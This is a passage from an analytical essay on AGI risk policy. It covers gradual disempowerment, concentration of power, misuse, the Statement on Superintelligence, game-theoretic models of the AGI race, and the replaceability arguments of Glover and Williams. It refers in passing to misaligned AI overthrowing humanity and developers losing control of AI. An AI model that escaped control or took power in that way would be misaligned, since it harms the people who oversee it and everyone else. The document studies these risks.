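A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Someone who puts an 80% chance on the pessimistic answer to each question, given the answers before it, arrives at a 51% chance of catastrophe, and someone who puts 50% on each arrives at 12.5%. Both results are far below the more than 90% that MIRI's leaders give if governments do not act. But they are above the roughly 7% at which another year of waiting is worthwhile, if safety research removes a tenth of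 the risk each year. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say and finds that they prove less than they state. A reader who shares that judgement may still have good reason to want a delay.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of the future without any AI trying to seize it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment, and their argument has three premises:

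1. The economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AGI would do most of what people do for them better and more cheaply, and competition would push companies and governments to use it.
3. Institutions that no longer need people would drift away from human interests, and people with no labour to withhold could not pull them back.

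Therefore, humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI ever staged a takeover.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how people would first lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. AI-generated material would flood the culture and might exploit people's psychological weaknesses. The state would become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with little room for democracy. These changes could reinforce one another. For example, a government that raised most of its money from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters and more to listen to the companies.

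The most direct reply is that people can lose their wages without losing their income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would still own the companies and the computers, so whatever AI produced would belong to them. If AIs somehow earned wages, governments could tax away more than half. People would still have the money, so they would decide which films and ideas found a market. The few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and agree among themselves to prevent it. The essay guesses that if alignment is solved, a world in which everybody loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

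Defenders of the argument answer that people can own something without controlling it. Most shareholders have little idea what their companies do. A chief executive who sees that a practice is harmful may be unable to end it, because if one company stops, its competitors carry on.

Jedlička raises a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that does not resist its slide towards disaster. In their account, each change makes the next one worse, and nothing counteracts this. In reality, people organise against changes that threaten them, often in advance. A rumour of failure can ruin a sound bank, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the mere expectation of AGI could cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

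Resistance does make a smooth decline less likely, but it would work best before AGI had replaced most workers, because employers lose nothing when people they don't need go on strike. If resistance led to a violent upheaval, that would also count among AGI's harms.

### Concentration of power and income

Another argument against AGI is that it could give a few owners and officials lasting power over everyone else. AGI would replace wages with income from owning AI and the things it needs. A small minority owns most of these, so if people keep their property, most of the income would go to that minority, and their wealth would bring them political influence. A government with AI officials, police and soldiers would also no longer depend on large numbers of people who might refuse an order.

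*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this. Its author expects only a small fraction of people to have a large income from capital, and thinks power could become concentrated if elites let markets take their course while everyone else lost influence, or if a small group used AI to stage a coup. The author worries more about a coup because it would leave power in fewer hands.

The usual reply is that governments can share out the gains. In a group of 100 people, say, total income is 100 units a year. Half is wages, split equally among everyone, and half is profit, split equally among ten owners. Each owner gets 5.5 units and everyone else gets 0.5. AGI then raises total income tenfold, to 1,000 units, but all of it goes to the owners. A 10% tax, shared equally among all 100 people, would give each person 1 unit, twice what the non-owners had before.

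A very small tax could therefore prevent poverty if the gains were that large. But ten owners who controlled the government and needed nothing from the other 90 people might refuse to pay even that. Voters have a better chance of getting a tax, or a public stake in AI companies, while their work is still worth something.

Another remedy is to spread the technology. Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available, which would make it harder for any one company to dominate. But people who want to use superintelligence as a weapon would then have access to it too.

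### Misuse by small groups

Very few people want to cause mass death, and most of them lack the skill to do it. Most people who have the skill have careers and families, and no wish to kill anyone. AGI could give the skill to anybody who asked for it, and a single successful attack with an engineered virus could kill millions. If enough people have access, somebody will eventually cause a catastrophe.

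The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that some groups want to kill large numbers of people. It tried and failed to make effective biological weapons, then released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Amodei concentrates on biology when he discusses AI misuse in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

Even if very few people would attempt mass murder with AI, the chance that at least one succeeds could be high. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 million, or about 80 people worldwide, would make an attempt in a given year. If each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success that year would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%.

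The best reply is that attackers need materials and laboratory practice as well as instructions, and that AI also helps the defenders. Developers can make their models refuse dangerous requests, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and researchers can use AI to detect outbreaks and design vaccines. If such measures cut each attacker's chance of success to 0.1%, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall to about 8%. That would still add up to 55% over ten years, so the defences would have to keep improving. The number of would-be attackers is also uncertain, and 80 a year may be far too high. Terrorists have seldom tried to kill on this scale, and most of those who tried were incompetent.

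Measures against misuse can worsen the concentration of power. If only a few approved organisations may use the strongest systems, a cult will find it harder to obtain one, but those organisations will have an advantage over everyone else.

### Narrow AI as the alternative

Many opponents of AGI want the benefits of AI, and think that narrow AI could provide most of them. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers design drugs, but it cannot plan a project of its own or replace a civil service. Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. He proposes that developers avoid combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. His standard would allow a self-driving car, because it can do only one thing, and a chatbot that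 answers questions but does not pursue long projects by itself.

The actor Stephen Fry and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore make the same case in the institute's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Moore wants companies to develop tools for curing diseases rapidly, and calls superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". Neither man estimates how much of the benefit narrow tools could provide.

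The optimists' argument is about inexpensive thinking in general, but a tool for one task does not replace a researcher. If a step takes 20% of a project's time and a narrow tool makes it instantaneous, the project runs only 1.25 times as fast. To go five times as fast, researchers would need such tools for 80% of the work. By then, connecting the tools to a program that decides which one to use next might produce something close to AGI.

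Narrow AI greatly reduces the risk of losing control of AI, and it leaves people with work that institutions need. It does much less to prevent misuse, because software that designs medicines can also design poisons.

### Doubts about the benefits

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from Stellenbosch University, questions the assumption, shared by nearly everyone in this debate, that a safe superintelligence would be enormously useful. It starts from the premise that intelligence has many dimensions. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are each good at what they need to do, and none would necessarily gain from more intelligence of some other kind. A machine with every possible mental ability might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to be useful. A more limited machine would be easier to build but might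 lack the abilities a given problem requires.

The chapter also points out that problems such as poverty and climate change persist largely because solving them requires many self-interested people to change their behaviour. A superintelligence would have to find a solution that worked, that people found morally acceptable, and that they could afford to carry out in time, and such a solution may not exist. The chapter concludes that it would be foolish to worsen climate change now by building power-hungry data centres in the hope that superintelligence will repair the damage later.

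These doubts are more convincing for politics than for medicine. A cancer drug works without an international agreement, although getting it to everyone may require one. The chapter's doubts about the technology have also become less persuasive, since most of the work it cites on AI's limits dates from 2024 or earlier, and AI has improved very quickly since then. The doubts about benefits offer little reassurance about the dangers, because an AI would need the cooperation of billions of people to end poverty but could kill them without their consent.

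Together, the narrow alternative and the doubts about benefits can greatly lower the risk worth taking. If narrow AI could give people 400 more years, Bostrom's threshold would be 71% instead of 97%. If superintelligence also had only a one-in-ten chance of raising those 400 years to 1,400, launching it would raise life expectancy only if

(1 − x) · (0.1 · 1400 + 0.9 · 400) > 400, that is, only if x < 20%.

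The 400-year assumption is very generous to narrow AI. If narrow AI could raise remaining life expectancy to only 80 years, the threshold would be 62%.

Narrow AI would more dependably reduce the harm of delaying AGI. If it prevented half of all deaths, a one-year delay would need to lower a starting risk of 20% by only about 0.3 percentage points to be justified, instead of 0.6.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

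On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. One count put the number of signatures at 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

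The signatories disagree about much else. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, formerly the highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

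The Statement's prohibition would end once both conditions were met, unlike a permanent ban. Russell told Hardin that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The institute's open letter of March 2023, one of the earlier appeals that Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, asked developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A pause of fixed length can end before anyone has made AI safer, whereas the Statement's prohibition would last until someone had.

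In practice, the prohibition could last a very long time. The Statement doesn't say who would decide when scientists have reached a consensus, or how to measure public support. MIRI thinks that making superintelligence safe could take several generations of researchers. The Statement would also allow AGI under some definitions. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, so a system that only matched skilled professionals would be allowed. The press release uses a lower threshold, AI that outperforms all humans on "most" cognitive tasks.

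As evidence of public support, the institute released a poll of Americans in which 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The 64% is a better measure, because the 95% includes everyone who did not choose the status quo, including anyone who was undecided.

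The Statement does not say how to enforce a prohibition. MIRI, which wants one immediately, says it would have to be worldwide and require tight control over the computer hardware AI needs. MIRI believes that a ban in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough, and that a careful developer that stopped alone would do nothing to prevent reckless ones from continuing.

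## The case that AGI will be built whatever one developer does

Many of the people building AGI agree with MIRI that one careful developer could not end the race by stopping alone, but they conclude that they should carry on. Their argument has four premises:

1. Several companies and countries can build AGI, or soon will be able to.
2. Each would do better by building it first than if nobody built it.
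3. Each would rather race, with all the dangers of haste, than hold back and lose to a rival.
4. Nobody can enforce an agreement to stop.

Therefore, if one of them holds back, another will build AGI instead, and restraint by one changes only who wins.

In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, premise 2 means that T is greater than R, and premise 3 means that P is greater than S. These two inequalities are enough to make building the dominant strategy. The argument doesn't depend on R being greater than P, so it also holds in a deadlock, where nobody wants the race to stop.

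The premises don't fully support the conclusion, though. A rival who is certain to build AGI may still build it later than the leader would have, depending on how far behind the rival is. The rival's effort may also depend on the leader's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the argument as a payoff table in which racing is the dominant strategy, then objects that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

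### Companies and states

In May 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Amodei makes the same argument about companies today. He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast".

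Premise 4 is weak when the rivals are companies in one country, because a government can pass a law that binds them all, and no company would then lose to a domestic rival by obeying it. Amodei accepts that laws and industry standards could govern the race between companies in democracies, but adds that if all those companies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Competition between companies can explain why one won't stop alone, but the case against a government stopping them all has to rest on competition between states.

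Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give the country that has it "a decisive economic and military advantage". He makes this well-known case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares the advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could do decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even allow a country to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them.

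He supports premise 1 by arguing that China can compete. In 2024 it could already make chips good enough for AI, and over the previous decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal algorithms, or even a finished model, from poorly guarded American laboratories. He supports premise 4 by calling the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". By the time both governments took AGI seriously enough to fear it, each would also believe that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. The temptation to break the treaty and race ahead would be too strong.

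Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large enough lead to take time for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment, rather than race at full speed to the end. This is possible with a lead of two years but not two months. So even in his view, the leader can pause without losing, as long as the pause is shorter than its lead.

Parts of his case also suggest that China's progress depends on America's. He expects dramatic advances in AI to make the Chinese government realize what it could lose by being behind, and China to catch up partly by stealing American work. If American companies slowed down, China would have fewer advances to alarm it and less to steal. It might still build AGI by itself, but probably later, so American restraint would affect when AGI is built as well as who builds it first.

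### No difference, or a worse result

People who argue that AGI will be built anyway often conflate the claim that one developer's restraint makes no difference with the claim that it makes things worse because a less careful developer builds AGI first. Both claims can't be true of the same case, because making things worse is a difference.

Anthropic has come close to arguing both that restraint by one developer is pointless and that it could be harmful. It used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors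 are blazing ahead". In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

A developer that claims its restraint would make no difference must show that a rival would build AGI about as soon and about as safely. If it claims that restraint would make things worse, it must instead show that the rival would be more dangerous and that the developer's own presence in the race does not add more danger than it removes.

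A simple calculation shows what the second claim requires. Suppose that company A's AGI would have a risk a of causing a catastrophe and company B's a risk b, and that A has a probability w of winning if it competes. Suppose also that competition makes both companies hurry, which adds h to the risk whoever wins. Without A, the risk is b. With A, it is wa + (1 − w)b + h. Competing therefore makes the world safer only if

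w(b − a) > h.

If a is 10%, b is 15% and A has an even chance of winning, A should compete only if the extra haste adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the risk. If A has a one-in-five chance, the limit is one point. A could also do some good without winning, by publishing safety research or pressing for better laws. But the calculation leaves out any time safety researchers would gain if A's withdrawal delayed AGI.

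### The suicide region

The finance researcher David Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether premise 3 is true, even though one might expect a large enough risk of death to stop anyone from racing.

Tan starts from real options theory, which puts a value on being able to wait. An oil company unsure of future prices, for instance, may do well to put off drilling an expensive well, because waiting can save it from a costly mistake. In a race, waiting can also lose the prize, and it doesn't protect the one who waits if a rival's mistake would kill everyone.

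In the model, two identical players can each deploy AGI at a cost I. AGI is worth V to the winner and has a probability π of being safe, which rises with time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

- for the player who deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other player: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

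The table gives an example in which AGI is worth 60, costs 10 to deploy and has a 50% chance of being safe.

Table 5: Expected payoffs in Tan's model, with illustrative numbers

| Loss to each player in a catastrophe (D) | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −480 | −500 | 0 |

In the first row, both players expect to lose if anyone deploys AGI, but the one who goes first loses 20 less. That difference is still 20 if the catastrophe is ten times as bad.

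In the first row, a player with no rival would deploy AGI only if it was worth more than 120, because otherwise the expected payoff would not be above zero. In a race, each player deploys if AGI is worth more than 20. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", in which players deploy AGI although they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If D rises to 1,000, the top of the range rises from 120 to 1,020. A planner who cared about both players would count the loss twice and, in the first row, deploy only if AGI was worth more than 220.

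Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a plainer version of the argument, applied to Washington and Beijing. In that version, no company would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding for a normal market, but a country might if the prize was the world and the explosion would hit it anyway.

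Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating, so a player who waits comes second, and he leaves the last column of the table out of the comparison. If each player could count on the other to hold back, both would do so, because 0 is better than −30. Tan acknowledges that RAND researchers who modelled the choice before a race begins found that cooperation could be stable. His own model can't show that AGI will be built regardless, because he assumes that the rival will build it.

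The same payoff structure can produce all three basic games, depending on how much AGI is worth. Suppose that if both players race, each has an even chance of going first. With D at 100, the game is a stag hunt when AGI is worth between 20 and 120, a prisoner's dilemma between 120 and 220, and a deadlock above 220. The whole suicide region is a stag hunt, in which the players race only because neither trusts the other to stop.

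Tan also assumes that one player's AGI would be no safer if the other dropped out. But a developer with nobody close behind could spend longer on testing. If B used that time to raise the chance that its AGI is safe from 50% to 75%, A's expected loss from holding back would fall from 50 to 25, which is better than losing 30 by going first. The expected losses from catastrophe would no longer cancel out, and a larger D would give A a stronger reason to hold back.

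The model can also represent the fear that a less careful rival will win. If A thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe but B's only 40%, A expects to lose 60 rather than 50 by letting B go first. Tan calls this added reason to race the "saviour premium". The premium equals D times the difference in safety, so the people most afraid of catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry. In this example, it is large enough that A would deploy first even if AGI were worth almost nothing. Tan names Altman, Amodei and Musk as leaders who have each justified competing by the belief that they would be safer than their rivals, though at most one of them can be running the safest company.

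Tan predicts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not stop the race, because it would raise only the players' estimate of D. But a disaster could also persuade them that AGI is less likely to be safe. If π fell from 50% to 10% in the example, being first would bring an expected gain of 6 at a cost of 10, so neither player would want to go first unless the prize was much larger.

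Monitoring a rival could make the race safer or more dangerous. Early in the race, reliable monitoring could show each side that the other was years from deploying AGI, giving both time to be careful. Near the end, it could show the trailing side that it was about to lose, and that side might launch an unsafe system at once to avoid defeat. Tan argues for this last-minute sprint in words, without deriving it from the equations. The sprint also requires the trailing side to have a system it can launch, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

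One remedy in the model is to share the prize. In the first row of the table, if the second player received about 45% of the prize, neither would deploy AGI until it was worth 220. A penalty of 200 (twice D) on whoever deployed an unsafe AGI would have the same effect. Tan proposes that developers post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy AGI without a safety certificate. He concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but says smaller sums would help.

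As evidence for the model, Tan notes that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. But governments would also have sped up if they thought the experts were wrong.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Even if someone else is certain to build AGI, building it may still be wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he didn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or a torturer could offer the same excuse, since there is always someone else willing to do the work. Yet he thinks anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find the excuse very hard to refute.

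Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute the argument. Described accurately, the scientist is "taking a job that someone equally qualified would otherwise take", and if everyone did that, the weapons research would go on as before. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can lead to much worse results. For example, a country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed.

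Glover rejects the excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go as hungry as they did after the first raid. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch.

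This reasoning applies to harms that come in degrees. One developer's choice may not affect whether AGI is ever built, since that is a yes-or-no outcome, but developers can build it more or less hastily. If each of ten developers adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction by hurrying, each is responsible for about eight million expected deaths, even if AGI was certain to be built.

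When an action would make no difference to the main result, Glover looks at its side effects and at what else the person could do. A scientist who turns down the weapons job could do useful research instead, which the person who takes the job might never have done. A refusal on principle can also make the work less respectable. Some side effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. When people sell a falling currency, for example, confidence drops and more people sell. But he doesn't think such effects always decide the question. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and can find no other work, the excuse may be valid, but a refusal by somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell could have made an enormous difference.

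A leading AI company is much more like Russell than the obscure scientist. Investors, rivals and governments watch what it does, so its decision to build AGI can draw others into the race, and a decision to stop might make some of them hesitate. A programmer the company could replace within a week can more plausibly use the excuse that AGI will be built anyway.

The philosopher Bernard Williams tells a similar story in *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book. George, a chemist, is in poor health, has small children and needs work. An older colleague offers to find him a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who is likely to pursue the research more zealously. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, would say that he should obviously take it. Williams objects that this leaves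 no room for the idea that people are responsible for their own actions in a way they are not for anyone else's.

Williams's point was that George's deepest commitments are part of who he is, and he can't be expected to set them aside whenever other people's plans make that the most useful thing to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, Williams did not claim that George must refuse. Glover replies that people who keep their hands clean often do so at others' expense. Glover can admire someone who can't bring himself to do a terrible thing, but still think the decision wrong.

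George has a better excuse than an AI company does, because he could reduce the harm by working more slowly than his more zealous replacement would. A company that wants to keep a careless rival from winning has to work at least as fast as the rival, so it does more of what it says is dangerous. Williams also doubted that George's choice would influence anyone, since George was not a public figure, but the head of a leading AI company is one.

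On Glover's approach, replaceability excuses a developer only if a rival would build AGI about as soon and at least as dangerously. The developer's own work must also neither speed up the race nor keep the developer from doing something better. Someone who agrees with Williams may think even meeting these conditions is not enough. Glover added that when the excuse is valid, it may sometimes be better not to publicise it. If every developer believes somebody else will build AGI, they may all build it for that reason, including some who would have preferred to stop.

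The excuse also applies only to what a rival would have done anyway. A company can't use it to justify testing its models less than the rival would, or opposing a law that would bind them both. If it competes only because others would continue without it, it should welcome any rule that could make them all stop.

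## The case that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

Whether rivals would keep an agreement depends on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking the agreement even when it knows that the other is keeping it. In a stag hunt, each side does better by keeping the agreement as long as the other does too, so the main problem is trust. Several researchers argue that AGI is dangerous enough to make the race a stag hunt, because a developer that builds it alone can still lose control of it.

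### How dangerous AGI has to be

A small model shows how the argument works. Two rivals each decide whether to build superintelligence. A world in which nobody builds it counts as 0 for both. Winning is worth W, and losing to the rival is worth L, which is usually negative. Doom costs each side |D|, whoever causes it. Let p be the probability that the first superintelligence causes doom, and suppose that each side has an even chance of winning if both build. One side's expected payoffs are then

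- if it builds alone: (1 − p)W − p|D|
- if neither builds: 0
- if both build: (1 − p)(W + L)/2 − p|D|
- if only its rival builds: (1 − p)L − p|D|

Building alone beats joint restraint only if (1 − p)W is greater than p|D|, that is, only if

p < W/(W + |D|).

If the risk of doom is above a certain threshold, a side that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so if they think doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, they should prefer joint restraint to building alone.

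Table 6: One side's expected payoffs when W = 10, L = −10 and |D| = 90

| Chance of doom | Builds alone | Neither builds | Both build | Only the rival builds | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

The threshold does not depend on L, the penalty for losing, because a side that builds alone cannot lose to its rival. Even an intense fear of Chinese superintelligence therefore gives an American government no reason to break an agreement that China is keeping.

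The fear does matter if China is building. Joining the race then raises a side's expected payoff by (1 − p)(W − L)/2, which is positive whenever winning is better than losing and doom is not certain. So in the second row of the table, each side still builds if it expects the other to, even though both would much prefer that neither did.

The game can also be a deadlock when the risk is very low. If losing were worth 0 instead of −10, both sides would rather race than have a world without superintelligence as long as the risk p was below about 5.3%. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma between about 5.3% and 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%.

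Building nuclear weapons is often a prisoner's dilemma, because a country gains by having weapons its rival lacks. Using them is closer to a stag hunt. Neither country wants to strike if the other won't, because it would suffer retaliation, but each would rather strike first than second. On this argument, building a dangerous superintelligence is more like using nuclear weapons than building them.

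### Building carefully or building fast

Models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take. Care lowers the chance of disaster but slows the team down. Teams take less care when they are more hostile to one another, and knowing more about a rival's progress can also make disaster more likely. Two assumptions of the model are that every team is trying to build AI and that disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy. Much of the later work changes one or both of them.

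Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, look more closely at why countries would hurry. The three work at RAND, the American research organisation where Flood and Dresher devised the original game. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Four quantities decide what they do:

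- A is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country.
- x is the probability that a country at the normal pace comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one-half.
- c is the cost to each country of the extra danger if either of them accelerates.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

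(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the gain from accelerating alone, the race is a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt. For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, and coming first is worth 60 more than coming second. The gain is 12, so the dividing line between the two games is c = 12.

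Table 7: One country's expected payoffs in the RAND model when A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3

| Cost of the extra danger (c) | Accelerates alone | Neither accelerates | Both accelerate | Only the rival accelerates | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 70 | 65 | 53 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 62 | 70 | 50 | 38 | Coordination game |

Despite the paper's title, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only under certain conditions. The model assumes that exactly one of the countries is certain to build AGI, and covers only how fast they go. In the model, holding back means building carefully, and even the country that comes second benefits. The model can't show that AGI will be built regardless, because it assumes this, and it can't show whether rivals would agree to do without AGI.

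Another assumption is that both countries bear the full cost c as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful one finishes first. This may make racing look more attractive than it is, because a country whose rival has accelerated adds no danger by doing the same. If the cost instead arose only when an accelerated project won, the same numbers would make accelerating alone worthwhile only if c was below about 17. If c was above 40, a country would do better to stay careful even while its rival accelerated.

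Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated game, in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives and earn some money from ordinary AI in the meantime. The countries can then agree to keep to the normal pace and enforce the agreement with a grim trigger, the threat of permanent defection that Nash described.

Suppose c is 5, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without AGI, a country earns 10 if neither accelerates, 8 if both do, and 14 if it accelerates alone. If each round has a 30% chance of producing AGI, keeping the agreement is worth 93.3 and breaking it is worth 91.5, so both countries keep it. If the chance is 50%, keeping the agreement is worth 80 and breaking it is worth 82. Breaking it becomes the better choice when the chance rises above about 38%.

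An agreement could therefore last for years and then collapse as AGI came within reach. The RAND model keeps the chance of AGI the same in every round. If that chance rose over time and both countries foresaw the collapse, the threat of future punishment would also be weaker from the start.

### Why winning may be worth less than it seems

Countries are tempted to race because of what they expect to gain by building AGI alone. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for wanting to do this are also reasons to doubt that it is worth doing. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and ask what would follow.

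One likely result of a race is war. A government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres first. The leading country would be safe only if its rival did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race. But a rival that doesn't understand superintelligence is not racing to build it, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader little time for safety. The leader also loses its lead if rivals can steal its work, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

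Losing control of the AI would also be more likely. The leader's advantage would be decisive only if its AI improved too quickly for anyone to catch up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even if people kept control, those in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so the United States could win the race and stop being a democracy.

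This is a strong argument against people such as Aschenbrenner, who accepts both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring only a gradual advantage, though that person also has less reason to race. The argument about democracy may also fail to persuade the people who make the decision, because a president who expected to control the system might count power over other citizens as a gain.

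Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a rational government could still build superintelligence. They imagine an American government that thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if America does not. The government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. On these numbers, an agreement would only have to bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, not to zero, for the government to prefer not to build.

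The example also depends on treating defeat and extinction as equally bad. When scientists on the atomic bomb project considered whether a test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The American government would hold back if it thought extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance and expected China to keep control of its AI.

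*Against racing to AGI* turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by changing one payoff at a time. Only how the payoffs rank matters, not their exact size.

Table 8: One side's payoffs at each step in *Against racing to AGI*

| Step | Races alone | Neither races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A joint race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
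| Winning brings less power | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A warning about AI can turn the game into a stag hunt only if it lowers the value of racing alone or raises the value of joint restraint. Making a joint race more dangerous is not enough. In the second row, racing together is worse for both sides, but each still gains by racing whatever the other does. A warning can therefore be correct and still give neither side a reason to stop alone.

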